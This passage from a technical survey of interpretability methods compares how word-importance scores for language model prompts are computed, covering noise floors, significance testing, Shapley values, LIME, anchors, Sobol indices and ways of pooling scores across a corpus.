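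The implication test allows for paraphrase but handles omitted facts poorly. A second model judges whether the new text implies the old sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and Rezaee and colleagues discard the "neither" option. But when an edit removes a fact, the new text will often leave that fact out, which is the "neither" case. The score then depends on which of the two remaining options the second model rates higher, though neither fits well.

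### A variant that averages over replacements

The probabilistic attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues combines a fixed answer with the averaging over plausible replacements that Kim and colleagues used for classifiers. The model under study supplies the replacement probabilities itself, so there is no need for a separate masked language model. The score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{p(r\mid d)}{\sum_v B(v)\,p(r\mid d_{i\to v})}$$

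where $d_{i\to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$, and $B(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given the rest of the prompt. The sum covers the whole vocabulary. A model that reads from left to right gives the probability of a token only from what comes before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take account of what follows:

$$B(v)\;\propto\;p(v\mid d_{<i})\;p(d_{>i}\mid d_{<i},v)$$

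The first factor is the probability of $v$ after the preceding tokens. The second is the probability of the remaining prompt once $v$ is in place. Dividing by the total over all tokens makes the $B(v)$ values add up to 1.

A token's score is positive if it made the answer more probable than an average replacement would, and negative if it made the answer less probable. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B received a prompt with the headings "Passage" and "Question" that asked when the Cassini probe was launched. Its answer included the right year, 1997, followed by rambling text about declarative sentences. The model's tokenizer splits "Passage" in two, and the second piece, "age", had a negative score. "entence" was one of the replacements that fit the answer better. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the heading to "Sentence", the model's answer began "The answer is 1997". It gave the same answer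 when they used the non-word "Passentence".

Predictable tokens get low scores here too, and the formula sets a limit. If $q$ is the value of $B$ for the original token, the sum in the denominator is at least $q\,p(r\mid d)$, so

$$A_i\le\log\frac{1}{q}$$

With $q=0.95$, the score cannot exceed 0.05 in natural logarithms, even if the answer would be impossible without the token. With $q=0.01$, it can reach 4.6. Shilpika and colleagues found that scores near zero mostly belonged to positions where few other tokens would fit. They treat exceptions to this pattern, which were common in the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, as a sign that training had not converged well. Part of the pattern follows from the limit on the score alone, so the pattern is weaker evidence about training than it appears.

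The method also needs token probabilities for both the prompt and the answer, which are readily available only when the researcher runs the model locally. It repeats the calculation for every vocabulary entry at every position, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable tokens. They tested seven prompts on eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters.

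### Scoring the generated text

Hackmann and colleagues' underscore method needs only the text of a model's answers, which is often all that a customer of a closed model has. They collect three answers to the full system prompt and three to each version with one word masked. They pair each masked answer with an unmasked one, take the absolute difference between their scores, and average the three differences. They also mask common words such as "and", though in practice they would skip these to save money. The prompt "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" has seven words, so it takes 24 answers per question, three for the full prompt and 21 for the masked versions. The researcher can apply any number of scoring functions to these answers without calling the model again.

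Hackmann and colleagues used three functions to score the model's answers. One counts words, and another is the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for text with short sentences and short words. The third, topic similarity, converts the answer and the name of a topic into vectors and measures how closely the vectors align. The quality of this score depends on the program that produces the vectors. In a comparison of three such programs on 35 short paragraphs about five topics, one separated the topics clearly, while a multilingual program failed to tell the relevant topic from the others.

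Each function gives a separate ranking. "Concisely" might come first by word count and near the bottom by topic similarity. The numbers are in different units, so adding a change of 40 words to a change of 0.1 in similarity makes no sense. Reporting the signed average as well shows whether masking "concisely" made the answers longer or shorter.

### The noise floor

Hackmann and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so its answers vary from run to run. Masking a word that has no effect therefore still produces a difference, and because the score uses the absolute value, every difference counts as importance. The noise floor is the expected score of a word that has no effect.

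Assume that the scores of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that masking changes nothing. The difference between two draws is then normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

$$E\left|a-a'\right|=s\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.13\,s$$

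If answers to the full prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 40 words, a word with no effect will score about 45.

Collecting more answers doesn't lower this floor, because the published formula takes the absolute value of each pair's difference before averaging. Each absolute difference has an expected value of $1.13s$, so their average does too. Hackmann and colleagues suggest raising the number of answers from three to five for more reliable scores. This would make the scores vary less, but around the same floor.

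The alternative is to average the $N$ scores on each side first and take the absolute difference between the two averages. Each average has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt N$, so the floor becomes $2s/\sqrt{\pi N}$, or about $0.65s$ with three answers. The order of the two steps also affects how easy it is to distinguish a real effect from noise. The last column below gives the expected score of a word whose masking shifts the average by one standard deviation.

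| Calculation | Word with no effect | Word that shifts the average by $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference for each pair, any number of pairs | $1.13s$ | $1.40s$ |
| Average three answers a side first | $0.65s$ | $1.09s$ |
| Average 30 answers a side first | $0.21s$ | $1.00s$ |

With the published formula, a word with a substantial effect scores only about a quarter more than a word with none. But one advantage of the pairwise version is that its score rises when masking a word makes the answers more erratic without changing their average. In that case, the expected signed difference between the averages is still zero.

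Within a single prompt, the floor is about the same for every word, so it mainly blurs the ranking. In a corpus, it can also bias the ranking, because some texts produce more variable answers than others. Suppose answers to factual questions vary in length by 10 words and stories vary by 80. A word that occurs only in story requests and has no effect will score about 90, so it will rank above a word that changes the length of factual answers by 50 words, which will score about 50.

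Label flips also have a baseline rate, since the label can change even when the prompt doesn't. If a model gives answer $c$ with probability $p_c$, two independent answers to the same prompt disagree with probability $1-\sum_c p_c^2$. For a model that answers "prime" 80% of the time and "composite" 20%, this is 32%.

### How ZIP tests for noise

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also measure the noise. For each word, they rerun the unedited prompt as many times as there are edited versions, then compare the two groups of scores using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This test ranks all the scores together and adds up the ranks in each group. If the edited prompts take most of the top ranks, the test returns a small p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the edits had no effect. The researchers call a word "significantly important" if its p-value is below 0.05.

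Because the test uses ranks, it does not require normally distributed scores, but it has little power in small groups. If each version of the prompt supplies one score, a word with only three surviving edits cannot pass a two-sided test, because the p-value is 0.10 even when all three edited prompts outscore all three repeat runs. With four on each side, it can fall to 0.03. Counting each test question as a separate score would enlarge the groups, but the scores would no longer be independent, since the same questions recur in every version.

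The test shows whether a word's effect exceeds the noise, but the ZIP score still includes that noise. GPT-4o mini's scores for the prompt "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information in the problem description" suggest that the noise may be a large part of the score. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, "description" scored 30.71, "ignore" 30.42 and "irrelevant" 30.30. On GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems, "irrelevant" scored 6.51 and "description" 6.41. The scores are close together within each dataset and far apart between the two, as one would expect if much of each score came from answers that change even without an edit. All these words passed the test, so the edits probably add something. Subtracting the disagreement among the repeat runs would show how much.

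### DBSA: comparing two sets of answers

Reducing each answer to one number, such as its length, discards most of what it says. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, introduced, compares whole sets of answers by their meaning. For each word in a prompt, the procedure is:

1. Find every position where the word occurs.
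2. Choose several close replacements. The design calls for nearest neighbours in an embedding space, but in the experiments GPT-4 supplied synonyms. For "defendant" they were "accused", "respondent" and "litigant".
3. Collect a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the prompt with one replacement. The published code defaults to 40 answers per prompt.
4. Turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model.
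5. Measure the distance between the two sets of vectors and test whether chance could explain it.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over the replacements, and then over the positions.

The fifth step is where DBSA takes account of noise. Rauba and colleagues compute the similarities between pairs of original answers, which they call $P_0$, and the similarities between original and edited answers, which they call $P_1$. The first list shows how much the answers vary when nobody has edited anything. If the edit has no effect, the second list should look the same. These two lists alone leave out how similar the edited answers are to one another, and the energy distance, which DBSA uses as its score, includes this too. With $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as independent answers to the original prompt, $Y'_1$ and $Y'_2$ as independent answers to the edited one, and $\delta$ as a distance between two answers,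 it is

$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\delta(Y_1,Y'_1)-\mathbb{E}\,\delta(Y_1,Y_2)-\mathbb{E}\,\delta(Y'_1,Y'_2)$$

If the average distance is 0.30 across the edit, 0.10 among the original answers and 0.12 among the edited ones, then $E=0.60-0.10-0.12=0.38$.

The formula printed in the paper has the same form but uses similarity instead of distance, which reverses the sign. With similarity defined as one minus distance, the same example gives $1.40-0.90-0.88=-0.38$, so the words that change the answers most would get the lowest scores. The test in the fifth step would also fail, returning p-values near 1 for the strongest effects. The code in the paper's appendix correctly uses cosine distances, so anyone implementing DBSA should follow the code.

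The cosine distance has a less obvious consequence. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus their dot product, and the formula simplifies to

$$E=\lVert m-m'\rVert^2$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the average vectors of the two sets. Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly because it should reflect more than the average of a distribution, but with cosine distances it reflects only the average. Suppose the original answers point north, east, south and west equally often, and after the edit they point only north or south. Both averages are zero, so $E$ is zero, although half of the original answers have disappeared. Ordinary Euclidean distance avoids this problem. In their own tests, Rauba and colleagues found that cosine and Euclidean distances ranked words similarly, so the difference may seldom matter in practice.

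This score also has a noise floor, because two samples from the same distribution never have exactly the same average. With $n$ answers on each side, and cosine distances as in the code, a word with no effect has an expected score of $2/n$ times the average distance between two independent original answers. With 40 answers on each side, that is a twentieth of the average distance. This floor shrinks as the researcher collects more answers, unlike the floor in the pairwise formula of Hackmann and colleagues.

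To test a score, DBSA pools the 80 vectors, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of 40 and computes $E$ again. It repeats this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an $E$ at least as large as the original. The test doesn't require the distribution to have a particular shape. The researcher has to shuffle the answers, not the similarities between them. The 1,600 similarities between answers from before and after the edit come from only 80 answers, so treating them as independent would make chance differences look significant.

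DBSA's results still depend on the embedding model, which might place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" close together. They also depend on the replacement words. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in output divided by the size of the edit, but their procedure doesn't divide by the size of the edit. Replacing a word that has no close synonym is a larger edit, so that word may score higher for that reason alone.

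### Averaged p-values and many words

The last step of DBSA averages p-values, and the average of several p-values is not a p-value. When a word has no effect, a valid p-value falls at or below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. An average can fall that low more often than 5% of the time, or less often, depending on how the individual p-values are related.

If the p-values from different replacements are independent, using their average as a p-value is far too cautious. With three replacements that have no effect, the average is 0.05 or less in only about 1 in 1,800 cases. If the p-values are related, the average can be too lenient. For example, suppose the first p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second is 0.10 minus the first when the first is 0.10 or less, and equal to the first otherwise. Each is a valid p-value on its own, but their average is 0.05 or less 10% of the time,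 twice as often as it should be. The false positive rate cannot be more than double the intended level, so doubling the average gives a valid p-value.

Averaging can also hide a strong effect. If three replacements have p-values of 0.001, 0.60 and 0.80, their average is 0.47, and the word appears to have no significant effect. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of replacements, gives 0.003. Rauba and colleagues applied DBSA to a description of a patient with heart failure and found that none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. They took this as confirmation that the model was stable, but the result only weakly supports that conclusion because averaging may have hidden a strong effect from a single replacement.

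Testing many words raises the risk of flagging some that have no effect. ZIP and DBSA both apply the 0.05 threshold to each word separately. In a prompt of 50 words that all have no effect, an exact test at that threshold would flag two or three on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of flagging at least one is 92%. A Bonferroni correction for 50 words lowers the threshold to 0.001. DBSA's 500 shuffles cannot establish a p-value below about 0.002, so it would need more shuffles for any word to meet the corrected threshold.

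Avoiding false positives is harder across a corpus because there are more words to test. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would produce about 250 false positives if no word mattered, and the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.00001. A researcher who can accept a few false positives may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the words declared important. This allows a less strict threshold when many words have real effects.

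## Words that matter only together

Because leave-one-out editing changes one word at a time, it can misjudge words whose effects depend on one another. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and a classifier outputs 1 if it labels the review negative and 0 otherwise. The table compares an either-word classifier, which labels a review negative if it contains at least one of the words, with a both-words classifier, which requires both.

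| Words left in the review | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "terrible" only | 1 | 0 |
| "awful" only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the either-word classifier, deleting just "terrible" or just "awful" leaves the other word in the review, so the label stays negative. Both words therefore score 0, although deleting both would change the label. With the both-words classifier, deleting either word changes the label, so each scores 1. These leave-one-out scores add up to 2, but deleting both words changes the output by only 1, so the sum counts the same effect twice.

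Measuring probabilities instead of labels usually reduces the first error, but to remove both, a researcher has to edit several words at once.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The researcher starts with every word removed, restores the words one at a time, and credits each word with the change that follows its return. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders:

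$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_R\left[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of words, $R$ is an order, $P_i^R$ is the set of words that return before word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present.

With the either-word classifier, the word that returns first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. With the both-words classifier, the word that returns last gets the 1. Each word comes first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so its credit averages 1/2 under either classifier, and the two words' scores add up to the full change of 1. A score of 1/2 could therefore mean either that the other word makes this one redundant or that this word has no effect without the other.

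Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, list the conditions that only the Shapley value meets. A word that never changes the output scores zero, two words that always make the same change score the same, and when two outputs are added, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two outputs. They also show that the leave-one-out score is one component of the Shapley value, with a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of words. In a 20-word review, it has 5% of the weight, and the other 95% goes to texts with more words missing. Using these texts makes the problem of off-distribution inputs worse.

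The exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ combinations of words. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) puts the practical limit at about 15 or 20 inputs, and 20 words have 1,048,576 combinations. Researchers usually average over a random sample of orders instead, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds on such estimates can be loose. As with single edits, the scores also depend on what replaces an absent word. The replacement can be a fixed baseline or, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes, random draws from a set of baselines.

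### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes words at random and fits a linear formula to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the standard software does this. For a text with $d$ distinct words, it picks a number $s$ between 1 and $d$ at random, deletes $s$ randomly chosen words and runs the model. By default it makes 5,000 such texts. Each gets a weight

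$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

so texts with fewer deletions count for more. The setting $\nu$, which is 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weight falls. LIME then finds the coefficients that make

$$y\approx\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_j$$

fit best, where $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is still in the text and 0 if it isn't. The local score of word $j$ is $\beta_j$, the amount that its presence adds to the output according to this formula.

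If the classifier detects a single word, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. LIME's formula has no term for a pair of words, so it spreads a joint effect over the separate words. For a long review, Mardaoui and Garreau's equations imply that "terrible" and "awful" get about 0.37 each with the either-word classifier and 0.63 each with the both-words classifier. Without the weights, all four scores would be 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. The weights favour lightly edited texts, which moves the scores towards the leave-one-out results of 0 and 1.

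LIME and Shapley values do not always agree exactly. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, a model returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and without the weights, LIME's coefficients are about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 each for "about" and "everything", while the Shapley values are 0.67 and 0.17.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose $\nu$, and the choice can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one review, the coefficient of "came" was negative when $\nu$ was about 0.1 and positive when it was above 0.2.

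### Anchors

The anchor method keeps a word in place and varies the rest of the text. In the definition that Mor and colleagues use, the occurrence of word $w$ at position $i$ of text $d$ is an anchor if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\Delta_d}\left[f(x)=f(d)\mid (w,i)\in x\right]\ge\tau$$

where $f$ gives the model's label, $\Delta_d$ is the distribution of edited versions of $d$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The probability on the left is the precision of the anchor.

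*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) analyses the standard software, which has a default threshold of 0.95. It shows that the software's procedure amounts to independently replacing each word outside the anchor with "UNK" with probability 0.5. Mor and colleagues instead fill the gaps with words drawn from the 500 that a masked language model rates most probable.

With coin tosses and the either-word classifier, keeping "terrible" guarantees a negative label, so its precision is 1. The same is true of "awful", so both words are anchors. With the both-words classifier, keeping "terrible" preserves the label only when "awful" is also kept, which happens half the time. Neither word is an anchor on its own, but the pair is. The software can find such groups because it searches for the smallest set of words that reaches the threshold. In a restaurant review used as an example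 by Lopardo and colleagues, the anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97.

A word that has no effect on the label can still have high precision. A neutral word such as "film" has a precision of 0.75 with the either-word classifier, because at least one of the two negative words remains in three out of four cases. If a review contained five words that were each enough for a negative label, at least one would remain in 31 of 32 cases, so "film" would have a precision of 0.97 and count as an anchor. This may partly explain why common words such as "the" sometimes qualify as anchors in Mor and colleagues' work.

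Redundancy also makes the choice of anchor partly random, since many sets of words can reach the threshold. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors with the most heavily weighted words in a simple classifier of film reviews. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 for all positive reviews and 0.59 for those where the classifier's confidence was below 0.75.

### What each local score means

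| Local score | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | The change when only this word goes |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | The word's average contribution over all orders |
| LIME coefficient (default weights, long review) | 0.37 | 0.63 | The word's contribution in the best-fitting linear formula |
| Anchor precision | 1 | 0.5 | The chance that the label survives if this word stays |

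These differences also affect a corpus ranking. If "terrible" always appears next to another word that is enough for a negative label, leave-one-out puts it at the bottom and anchors put it near the top. Rescaling the scores would not reconcile the rankings, because the two methods order the words differently. A researcher should pool scores from only one method and name it alongside the ranking. Leave-one-out is suited to finding single edits that would change the output, and anchors to finding words that are enough to secure a label.

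### Sobol indices and the independence assumption

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output when all the inputs vary at random. For word $i$, the first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that the word explains by itself. The total index $S_{T_i}$ adds every joint effect in which the word takes part:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[y\mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)},\qquad S_{T_i}=\frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

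where $X_i$ records whether word $i$ is present and $X_{\sim i}$ does the same for all the other words.

Suppose separate coin tosses decide whether "terrible" and "awful" stay. The either-word classifier outputs 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so its output has a variance of 3/16. The average output is 1 when "terrible" is present and 1/2 when it is absent. The variance of these averages is 1/16, and dividing it by 3/16 gives a first-order index of 1/3. The total index measures how much the output varies with "terrible" when "awful" is held fixed. That variance is 0 if "awful" is present and 1/4 if it is absent, which averages to 1/8. Dividing by 3/16 again gives a total index of 2/3. The difference between the two indices, 1/3, is the joint effect.

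The both-words classifier has the same indices, so they show that the words interact but not whether the words are redundant or depend on each other. Keeping each word 95% of the time distinguishes the two cases. The first-order and total indices become 0.05 and 0.95 for the either-word classifier, and 0.49 and 0.51 for the both-words classifier.

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, found that the deletion rate matters in practice too. They ranked the words in 1,000 film-review texts by several methods, deleted up to 20 words from each text in order of rank, and scored how well the prediction held up. A lower score means the method found more of the words the prediction depended on. For a BERT classifier, leave-one-out deletion scored 0.531, better than the total Sobol index at 0.662 and every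 gradient method they tried. When they removed about 5% of the words at a time instead of half, the Sobol method's score fell to 0.527. Capturing joint effects therefore brought almost no gain on this task, although Fel and colleagues expect it to help on more complex ones.

The division of variance assumes that the inputs are mutually independent, as Mazo and Tournier state. A researcher can meet this assumption within one text by tossing a separate coin to decide whether to delete each word. But independent deletions ignore how words occur together in natural text, where a review that contains "terrible" is more likely than average to contain "awful". If the researcher relies on the natural variation between texts instead, the words carry overlapping information, and the variance no longer splits cleanly into separate shares.

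Mazo and Tournier note that Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley value to variance, remain usable when inputs are dependent. With the independent coin tosses above, each word gets its own 1/3 plus half of the joint 1/3, or 1/2. But when inputs are dependent, a variable can get credit for information that another variable already supplies. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ affects the outcome directly. Averaging over all six orders gives the three variables Shapley values of 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, even though $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is known. A word could likewise rise in a ranking because it tends to appear with an influential one.

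### Block sensitivity

Another approach is to count the separate groups of words that could each change the output. *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)* (2011) gives Nisan's original definition of this count, called block sensitivity, for functions of zeros and ones. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of positions where flipping the value changes the output. Its block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of positions such that flipping all the values in any one group changes the output.

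For a review that contains both words, the either-word classifier has a sensitivity of 0, because no single deletion changes the label. Its block sensitivity is 1, because deleting both words changes the label. The both-words classifier's sensitivity and block sensitivity are both 2.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted the idea to language. They replace the words in a group $P$ with plausible alternatives and measure how much the output varies, on a scale from −1 to 1:

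$$s(f,x,P)=\mathrm{Var}\left(f(X)\mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P\right)$$

$$bs(f,x)=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(f,x,P_i)$$

The maximum covers every way of dividing the text into non-overlapping groups.

In one example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the language model XLNet replaced "gorgeous" with other flattering adjectives, such as "brilliant" and "charming". The classifier rated every version positive, so the word's sensitivity was 0. Replacing a longer stretch of the sentence could change the rating to negative, and the sentence's block sensitivity was 0.93. The sentence "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" had three separate groups of words that could each reverse the label, and its block sensitivity was 1.88.

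In the exact calculation, each extra word doubles the number of possible groups. Hahn and colleagues drew ten replacements per group, so a 20-word sentence would take more than ten million model runs, not counting the search for the best division. They therefore tested only sequences of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of seven larger segments, at most $8n+256$ groups, or 416 for 20 tokens. On 20 short sentences where they could also test every group, the shortcut lowered the average block sensitivity from 1.59 to 1.35, but its results correlated with the exact ones at 0.95. Even single-word edits gave a correlation of 0.81.

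That last figure supports comparisons between sentences, but it is little evidence for the ranking of words. Block sensitivity is measured for a whole text, so a researcher who wanted word scores would still have to divide each group's score among its words. Hahn and colleagues used it to compare tasks. Sentiment and other simple classification tasks had low values, mostly below three, while tasks that require reasoning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, had the highest. Leave-one-out is therefore likely to miss redundant words more often in sentiment data, where several parts of a text often support the same label.

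### Interactions in 50 language models

Qin and colleagues measure joint effects directly. For a set of words $S$, they define the interaction as

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the output when only the words in $S'$ are visible. For two words, this is the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. The pair "terrible" and "awful" has an interaction of $1-1-1+0=-1$ with the either-word classifier and $1-0-0+0=1$ with the both-words classifier. The sign separates redundancy from mutual dependence, which neither Shapley values nor coin-toss Sobol indices do.

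Leave-one-out and Shapley scores can both be computed from interactions. A word's leave-one-out score is the sum of all the interactions that include it, so each joint effect counts in full for every word involved. The Shapley value instead divides each interaction equally among its words. For "terrible" with the either-word classifier, the leave-one-out score is $1+(-1)=0$ and the Shapley value is $1+(-1)/2=1/2$.

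Qin and colleagues measured interactions between words in multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, ARC and MMLU. They hid words from the question and the options in every combination and recorded the log odds of the correct answer each time. They repeated this under five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Most interactions were negligible, and the largest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce a model's outputs closely.

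These large interactions changed greatly between templates. When the model's answer changed, about half of them switched sign. Another 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed similar. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

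Interactions among few words were the most stable, and interactions among many words were the least stable. Instruction-tuned models, larger models, and models given worked examples in the prompt were more stable overall, mainly because their interactions among few words were more stable. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every input, were also more stable overall than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Tests with open-ended tasks and paraphrased prompts led to the same conclusions.

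Interactions among many words may be unstable partly because of the formula. An interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output shifted independently between templates with a standard deviation of $s$, the interaction would shift with a standard deviation of $32s$, compared with $2s$ for a pair. Qin and colleagues use a refined version of the calculation that favours fewer large interactions, which may reduce this effect, but their comparison still doesn't separate it from how the model handles complex combinations. Their placeholder tokens add uncertainty because most of these inputs have many words hidden. Word rankings are worth measuring under several templates, because the scores can change even when the answer doesn't.

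### A word that occurs several times

Occurrences of the same word can also be redundant. If "terrible" occurs three times in a review and one occurrence is enough for a negative label, editing any one of them doesn't change the label, but editing all three does. Editing all three tests whether the output depends on the word anywhere in the text, whereas a single edit tests only that occurrence.

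LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, while the anchor software tosses a coin for each occurrence separately. Lopardo and colleagues show how much this difference can matter, using a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". When the review contained "very" four times, the anchor usually included both words. When they added a fifth, "very" usually disappeared from the anchor, although the classifier still required it. If "good" stays in place, the probability that at least one "very" remains is 0.94 with four occurrences and 0.97 with five, so "good" alone meets the threshold of 0.95 only when there are five.

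Mor and colleagues identify anchors one occurrence at a time, but they delete every occurrence when testing their highest-ranked words. A word that writers often repeat could therefore do better or worse in the test than its score suggests. Editing all occurrences gives one score per text, which suits a ranking of words better. But it also removes more of the text and merges different uses of a word. In a review that calls the food "fine" and complains about a parking "fine", the word would get a single score for both uses.

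## From scores in single texts to one ranking for the corpus

After scoring every occurrence, a researcher still has to combine the scores into one number per word. This is hard because some words occur far more often than others. *A tool set for the quick and efficient exploration of large document collections* gives typical rates of about 60,000 per million words for "the", 200 for "table" and 1 for "xenophobia". Suppose that editing "table" moves the output by 0.10 on average, and editing "the" moves it by only 0.001, which may be noise. In a corpus of a million words, the scores add up to 20 for "table" and 60 for "the", so a ranking by sums puts "the" higher.

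Averaging removes this advantage, but it lets rare words rank highly by chance. The average for a word that occurs thousands of times is close to its true value, while the average for a word that occurs once is a single noisy score. Suppose a method wrongly flags 4% of unimportant occurrences as important. Among 1,000 unimportant words that occur once each, about 40 will have a perfect average of 1 and fill the top of the ranking.

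### Square roots, averages and entropy

Mor and colleagues score each occurrence of a word as important if it is an anchor and unimportant otherwise. An anchor is an occurrence that, when kept in place, usually preserves the label as other words change. Let $A^+(w)$ be the number of occurrences of $w$ that the method flags as important, and $A^-(w)$ the number that it does not. The table applies four pooling formulas to an invented corpus with only three words.

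| Word | $A^+$ | $A^-$ | Square root | Average | Probabilistic ($\alpha=0.5$) | Shrunken average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 960 | **6.3** | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| refund | 30 | 20 | 5.5 | 0.60 | **0.82** | **0.45** |
| zircon | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.00** | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The square root comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They add up a word's absolute local scores and take the root, which for yes-or-no scores gives

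$$G_{sq}(w)=\sqrt{A^+(w)}$$

Taking the root doesn't change the order of the words, so they are still ranked by their sums, and "the" comes first. Ribeiro and colleagues instead used the scores to choose a few texts to show a user. They rated each set of texts by the total importance of the words it covered, and the root makes very common words count for less in that total.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, objected that the sum assumes that words matter more because they occur more often. They proposed the average instead, which Mor and colleagues write as

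$$G_{av}(w)=\frac{A^+(w)}{A^+(w)+A^-(w)}$$

This ranks "zircon" first because of a single occurrence. Mor and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. For toy reviews that their classifier labelled genuine, the average ranked "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding" highest, while the top four words under the square root were "not", "but", "it" and "the".

The two groups disagree about which formula works better. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted words in order of rank and found that the square root did little better than a random order, while the average did much better. Mor and colleagues ran a similar test and found the average worst. The results probably differ because the groups deleted different words. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words of each text, so a ranking only had to order the words within a text correctly. Mor and colleagues removed only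 the top 20 words of the whole ranking, and removing a list of rare words leaves most texts unchanged. The plain average may therefore be adequate for comparing words within a text, but it produces a poor short list for a corpus.

Van der Linden and colleagues also proposed a score that penalises words whose importance is spread over several classes. With $A^+(w,c)$ as the number of flagged occurrences in texts that the model assigns to class $c$, the share of class $c$ in the word's importance is

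$$h_c(w)=\frac{\sqrt{A^+(w,c)}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{A^+(w,c')}}$$

The Shannon entropy of these shares, $H(w)=-\sum_c h_c(w)\log h_c(w)$, is zero when all the importance falls in one class and highest when it is spread evenly. The score is

$$G_h(w)=\left(1-\frac{H(w)-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)\sqrt{A^+(w)}$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. Suppose there are two classes, and at least one word is split evenly between them. If 36 of the 40 flagged occurrences of "the" are in one class and 4 in the other, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score falls from 6.3 to 1.2. If all 30 flagged occurrences of "refund" are in one class, it keeps its 5.5 and moves to the top.

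This score did better than the average in tests on newsgroup posts from 20 categories, but slightly worse on two-class sentiment data. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that with many classes, low scores in unrelated classes lower the average of a word that matters a great deal in one. But Mor and colleagues found that most words were anchors in at most one class, so the penalty rarely applied and "the" could keep its full score. The formula can also penalize relevant words such as "not", which may matter in every class because it reverses whatever follows it.

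### The probabilistic score

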